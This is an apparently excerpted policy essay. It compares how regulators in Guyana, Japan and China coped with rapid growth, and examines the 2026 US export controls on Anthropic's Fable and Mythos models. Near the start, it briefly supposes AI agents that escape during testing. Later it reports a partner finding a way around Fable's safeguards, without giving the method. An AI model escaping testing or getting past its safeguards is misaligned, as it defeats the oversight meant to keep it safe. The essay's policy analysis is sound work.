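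The EU also faces most of the five-year delay only once. Now that the AI Office has its powers, it can demand documents or order an independent evaluation of a model without waiting for new legislation. A broad law passed before a boom could therefore be more useful than a precise one passed during it. But if a new danger falls outside the law, as may be true of AI agents that escape during testing, legislators have to start again.

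### Guyana's oil boom

Guyana, a South American country of about 800,000 people, has already grown at explosive rates. It began producing oil in December 2019. Its economy grew by more than 30% in four of the next five years and was about five times as large by the end of 2024.

Guyana's government made its most important decision before the boom began. In 2016, a year after ExxonMobil's first big discovery, it signed a contract that lets Exxon and its partners use up to 75% of oil revenue to recover their costs. The companies and the government split the rest equally, and the government also receives a 2% royalty. When the companies claim the full 75%, the government gets $14.50 of every $100 of revenue. Guyana can't change these terms unless the companies agree. In 2023 it drew up a tougher contract with a 10% royalty, but that contract applies only to new areas, and the 2016 contract still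 covers all the oil Guyana produces.

The contract also lets the companies charge the cost of new fields against revenue from old ones. Like expensing, this reduces the government's share of the profit for as long as investment keeps growing. Christopher Ram, an accountant and lawyer, wants the government to make each new project pay for itself, according to Kaieteur News' *Ram urges Pres. Ali to ring-fence new oil projects* (2026). The government says it never discussed this with Exxon for the latest project, the $12.5 billion Longtail, according to The Rio Times' *Guyana Denies Exxon Advised on Cost Limit* (2026).

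Guyana has also struggled to check the costs that the companies claim. Kaieteur News reported in *ExxonMobil walks away with almost three times Guyana’s debt without being audited* (2026) that Exxon has recovered costs of almost three times the national debt, and that the country has yet to verify that none were inflated. The newspaper is hostile to the contract, but Exxon's own head in Guyana, Alistair Routledge, said that a dispute over $214 million of early costs was still waiting for an expert after two years, according to Kaieteur News' *Two years on, ICC yet to select expert* (2026).

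Guyana's Environmental Protection Agency relies on Exxon to monitor its own waste and report the results. Kaieteur News' *Exxon to police its own waste discharges under Longtail permit* (2026) calls this a strange system, although many countries let companies report their own pollution. Self-reporting works if the regulator has the staff and equipment to catch a false report.

Two citizens, Frederick Collins and Godfrey Whyte, took the agency to court for failing to enforce the insurance terms of an Exxon permit. In May 2023 a High Court judge, Sandil Kissoon, agreed with them and called the agency "derelict, pliant and submissive". He ordered it to obtain an unlimited guarantee from Exxon's parent company to pay for any oil spill, or to suspend the permit. The agency and the company both appealed. An appeal judge put the order on hold, on condition that Exxon provide a $2 billion guarantee.

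In May 2026 the Court of Appeal unanimously overturned the decision, according to Kaieteur News' *Fight for unlimited oil spill protection from Exxon heads to CCJ* (2026). The court held that neither the permit nor the law mentioned an unlimited guarantee, and that the judge had substituted his own decision for the agency's. In July it gave Collins and Whyte permission to appeal to the Caribbean Court of Justice. The appeal judges may well be right about the law, but oil output more than doubled while the courts were deciding how much spill protection the country was entitled to.

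Guyana's regulators had too little expertise, and the government had signed away much of its bargaining power before it knew how much oil there was. The number of things to inspect did not overwhelm the regulators, because just four ships were producing all the country's oil at the end of 2025.

### Japan's Pollution Diet

Japan's economy grew by about 10% a year from the mid-1950s to 1970. For much of that time the chemical company Chisso released mercury into the sea near the town of Minamata. In May 1956 a doctor reported that local people had an unknown disease of the nervous system. University researchers traced it to mercury in 1959. The government did not officially accept mercury as the cause until September 1968, a few months after Chisso had stopped using the process responsible. By then a second company had caused the same disease in Niigata. The authorities have certified about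 3,000 victims, and tens of thousands more have received some compensation.

In the twelve years between the first report and the government's admission, an economy growing by 30% a year would become about 23 times as large. Writing laws accounted for little of that delay. Japan had passed laws against water pollution in 1958 but did not apply them to Minamata until 1969. Under a broader 1967 law, environmental protection was supposed to be in harmony with economic development, which gave officials a reason to be lenient with industry.

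Victims' lawsuits, and cities that imposed stricter limits than the national government, put pressure on Japan's government to act. In late 1970 a special session of parliament, known as the Pollution Diet, passed 14 laws and removed the requirement that environmental protection be in harmony with economic development. A national environment agency opened the following year.

Enforcement then worked quickly. Sulphur dioxide levels in Japanese cities roughly halved between 1970 and 1975, and large companies were soon spending around a sixth of their investment budgets on pollution control. The new laws weren't the only cause of the decline. Levels had been falling since the late 1960s as companies switched to cleaner fuel, and the 1973 oil crisis slowed industry.

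### China's mines and smog

China's economy grew by about 10% a year for three decades after 1980. Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou found in 2005 that the Communist Party was more likely to promote provincial leaders whose economies had grown quickly. A local official who closed a dangerous mine could therefore harm his own career.

Nearly 7,000 people died in Chinese coal mines in 2002. Ruixue Jia and Huihua Nie found that death rates rose when the central government handed control of mines to the provinces, especially where officials and mine owners could collude more easily. In *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (2015), Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang found that workers at politically connected companies in several industries died at two to three times the rate of workers at other companies. The gap was smaller in provinces where safety targets affected officials' chances of promotion.

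China's central government closed thousands of small mines and began to judge officials on safety. By 2018 annual coal mine deaths had fallen to 333, although the country was producing far more coal. Some of the improvement in China's accident figures was probably false. From 2004 each province had a limit on accidental deaths, and officials could be denied promotion if their province exceeded it. Fisman and Wang found that suspiciously many provinces reported totals just below their limit.

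Officials falsified pollution data too. When China replaced locally controlled air monitors with automatic ones that sent readings straight to the central government, reported levels of one type of particle rose immediately by 35%, according to a 2022 study by Michael Greenstone, Guojun He, Ruixue Jia and Tong Liu. The government declared a "war on pollution" in 2014, and by 2020 fine particle pollution was about 40% lower than in 2013. Giving a regulator direct access to AI companies' incident logs would make it harder for the companies to mislead it in the same way.

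### How far do these cases carry over?

In Japan and China, the longest delay was in getting officials to act against industries they wanted to grow. Once national leaders decided to act, conditions improved greatly within five to ten years. Even five years would be a long time under explosive growth, since the economy would nearly quadruple.

An AI boom would be harder to regulate than the booms in Japan, China and Guyana in that governments could get less help from abroad. Japan and China were catching up with richer countries and could borrow their rules. Japan based its car exhaust limits on the American law of 1970, and China later copied European limits. Guyana could hire foreign auditors. In a worldwide AI boom, no country would have gone through the same thing earlier, and every government would want the same experts at once.

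The United States and the EU have stronger institutions, but most other countries would be closer to Guyana's position. Much of their growth would depend on a few foreign companies that knew far more about the technology than government officials did.

### The export controls on Anthropic

The American government's actions in June 2026 are the best evidence that officials can keep up. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing AI models with advanced hacking abilities. Companies could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were covered, using classified tests. The order explicitly withheld authority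 for mandatory licensing of new models.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that Anthropic had no reliable way to sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. The government had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The department used an "is informed" letter, which notifies a company that it now needs a licence. The letter takes effect immediately, whereas the government usually has to publish a draft and consider comments before issuing an ordinary rule.

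The two sides disagree about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help someone build a working cyber weapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the method had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It also said the letter gave no details of the government's concern.

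The government lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported. At the government's request, OpenAI had agreed to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. It received approval for a wider release in July.

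The dispute with Anthropic lasted 18 days. An economy growing by 30% a year would expand by about 1% in that time. If Sacks is right, the government found a serious danger and had it fixed far faster than any legislature could have. But if the reports are correct, the government learned of the danger from a company that invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power, and officials would not always have such a well-informed source.

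The legal basis was also weak. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a regulation about military intelligence in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but the order covered nearly all foreigners. The department's 2016 rules suggest that the mere possibility of access to a technology doesn't count as exporting it, and people who use a model online never see its underlying code. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to this kind of remote access, which suggests many legislators thought existing law didn't cover it. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenges the order.

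Export law is also poorly suited to the danger, because a company that could check its users' nationalities could have kept selling the model to Americans, some of whom might also want to build a cyber weapon.

### Rule or discretion?

A government can regulate by rule, announcing in advance what companies must do and applying the same test to all of them, or by discretion, deciding each case as it comes. The June action was mostly discretionary, and the testing framework that followed hasn't become a public rule. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August but would not disclose its contents or which companies had seen it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for information and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to produce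 the key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Critics on the left and right describe the result similarly. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies can't treat the framework as voluntary after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also calls it a de facto licensing regime.

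Secrecy makes it hard to tell regulation from favouritism. The Pentagon had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with hacking abilities similar to Fable's. It may have had good reasons for singling out Fable, but nobody outside the government can check them. The Center for American Progress warns that an administration could use the same power to give its own party early access to a new model and deny it to the opposition.

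There is a reasonable case for discretion, because no legislator could have described this particular weakness in advance and publishing the details might help attackers. But discretion also lets officials drop a restriction as quickly as they can impose it. Rozenshtein notes that the government wanted to settle quickly because a long ban could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry. Explosive growth would make the pressure to settle much stronger.

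Officials with discretion still need expertise. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complained that the government had not hired the experts it needed and was using an "almost vibes-based system" to approve models, according to PYMNTS.

A legislature can allow fast action and still set limits on it. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, three days after the aircraft's second fatal crash. It used emergency powers Congress had already given it and published the changes Boeing had to make before the aircraft could fly again. Anthropic accepts in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law. The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, but would require public disclosure and let courts review the decision.

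### Rules that adjust themselves

Legislators can also write rules that adjust without a new decision. The simplest is a threshold, which brings more companies under a law as they grow. The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on developers of models that took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. Suppose better methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. Two years later, a company could match a model trained right at the threshold with about a ninth of the computation, and its own model would fall below the threshold. Meanwhile, larger budgets would push many other models above it. The European Commission can change the number or add particular models, but officials must first notice the problem.

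Linking a threshold to growth can cause the opposite problem. American companies must notify the government of mergers above a certain value. Since 2005 the government has adjusted this threshold every year in line with national output, so that its workload doesn't grow just because the economy does. The threshold was $126 million in 2025 and would be about $1.7 billion after ten years of 30% annual growth. A small company with a dangerous model might then be sold without notifying the government, even though the danger would not have shrunk relative to the economy.

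Some rules automatically charge companies more when a measured harm gets worse. After 1973 Japan made factories pay a levy on their sulphur emissions to compensate people with pollution-related diseases. The government set the rate each year to cover the compensation. As emissions fell and the number of certified patients rose, companies paid more for each tonne, which gave them a stronger reason to cut pollution. Companies objected to paying for new patients when the air was much cleaner, and the government stopped certifying new patients in 1988. A similar levy could work for AI harms that officials can count, such as fraud, but not for a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet.

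Legislators can also cancel an automatic rule when it starts to hurt. In 1997 Congress created a formula that would cut the fees Medicare paid doctors for treating older patients if spending grew too fast. One cut took effect in 2002. Congress then blocked further cuts 17 times before abolishing the formula in 2015. A rule that paused AI training when models passed a danger threshold would probably face even stronger opposition, since it would take effect just when the models had become most valuable.

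Review dates are easy to ignore. In 1977 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to review its air quality standards every five years. The agency set a limit for lead in 1978 and didn't change it until 2008, when it made the limit ten times stricter after a court-ordered review.

A law that specifies what happens if officials do nothing may be more reliable. The 1976 chemicals law let a company start making a new chemical if the agency had not acted within 90 days, so an overworked regulator approved chemicals by default. In 2016 Congress changed the law to make companies wait for a decision. A similar rule for AI would bar companies from releasing an advanced model until the government had finished testing it. Delays would then cost companies money and make the public wait, as they do with new medicines. Since 2016, chemical reviews have often taken much longer than 90 days, and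 manufacturers have pressed the agency to speed them up.
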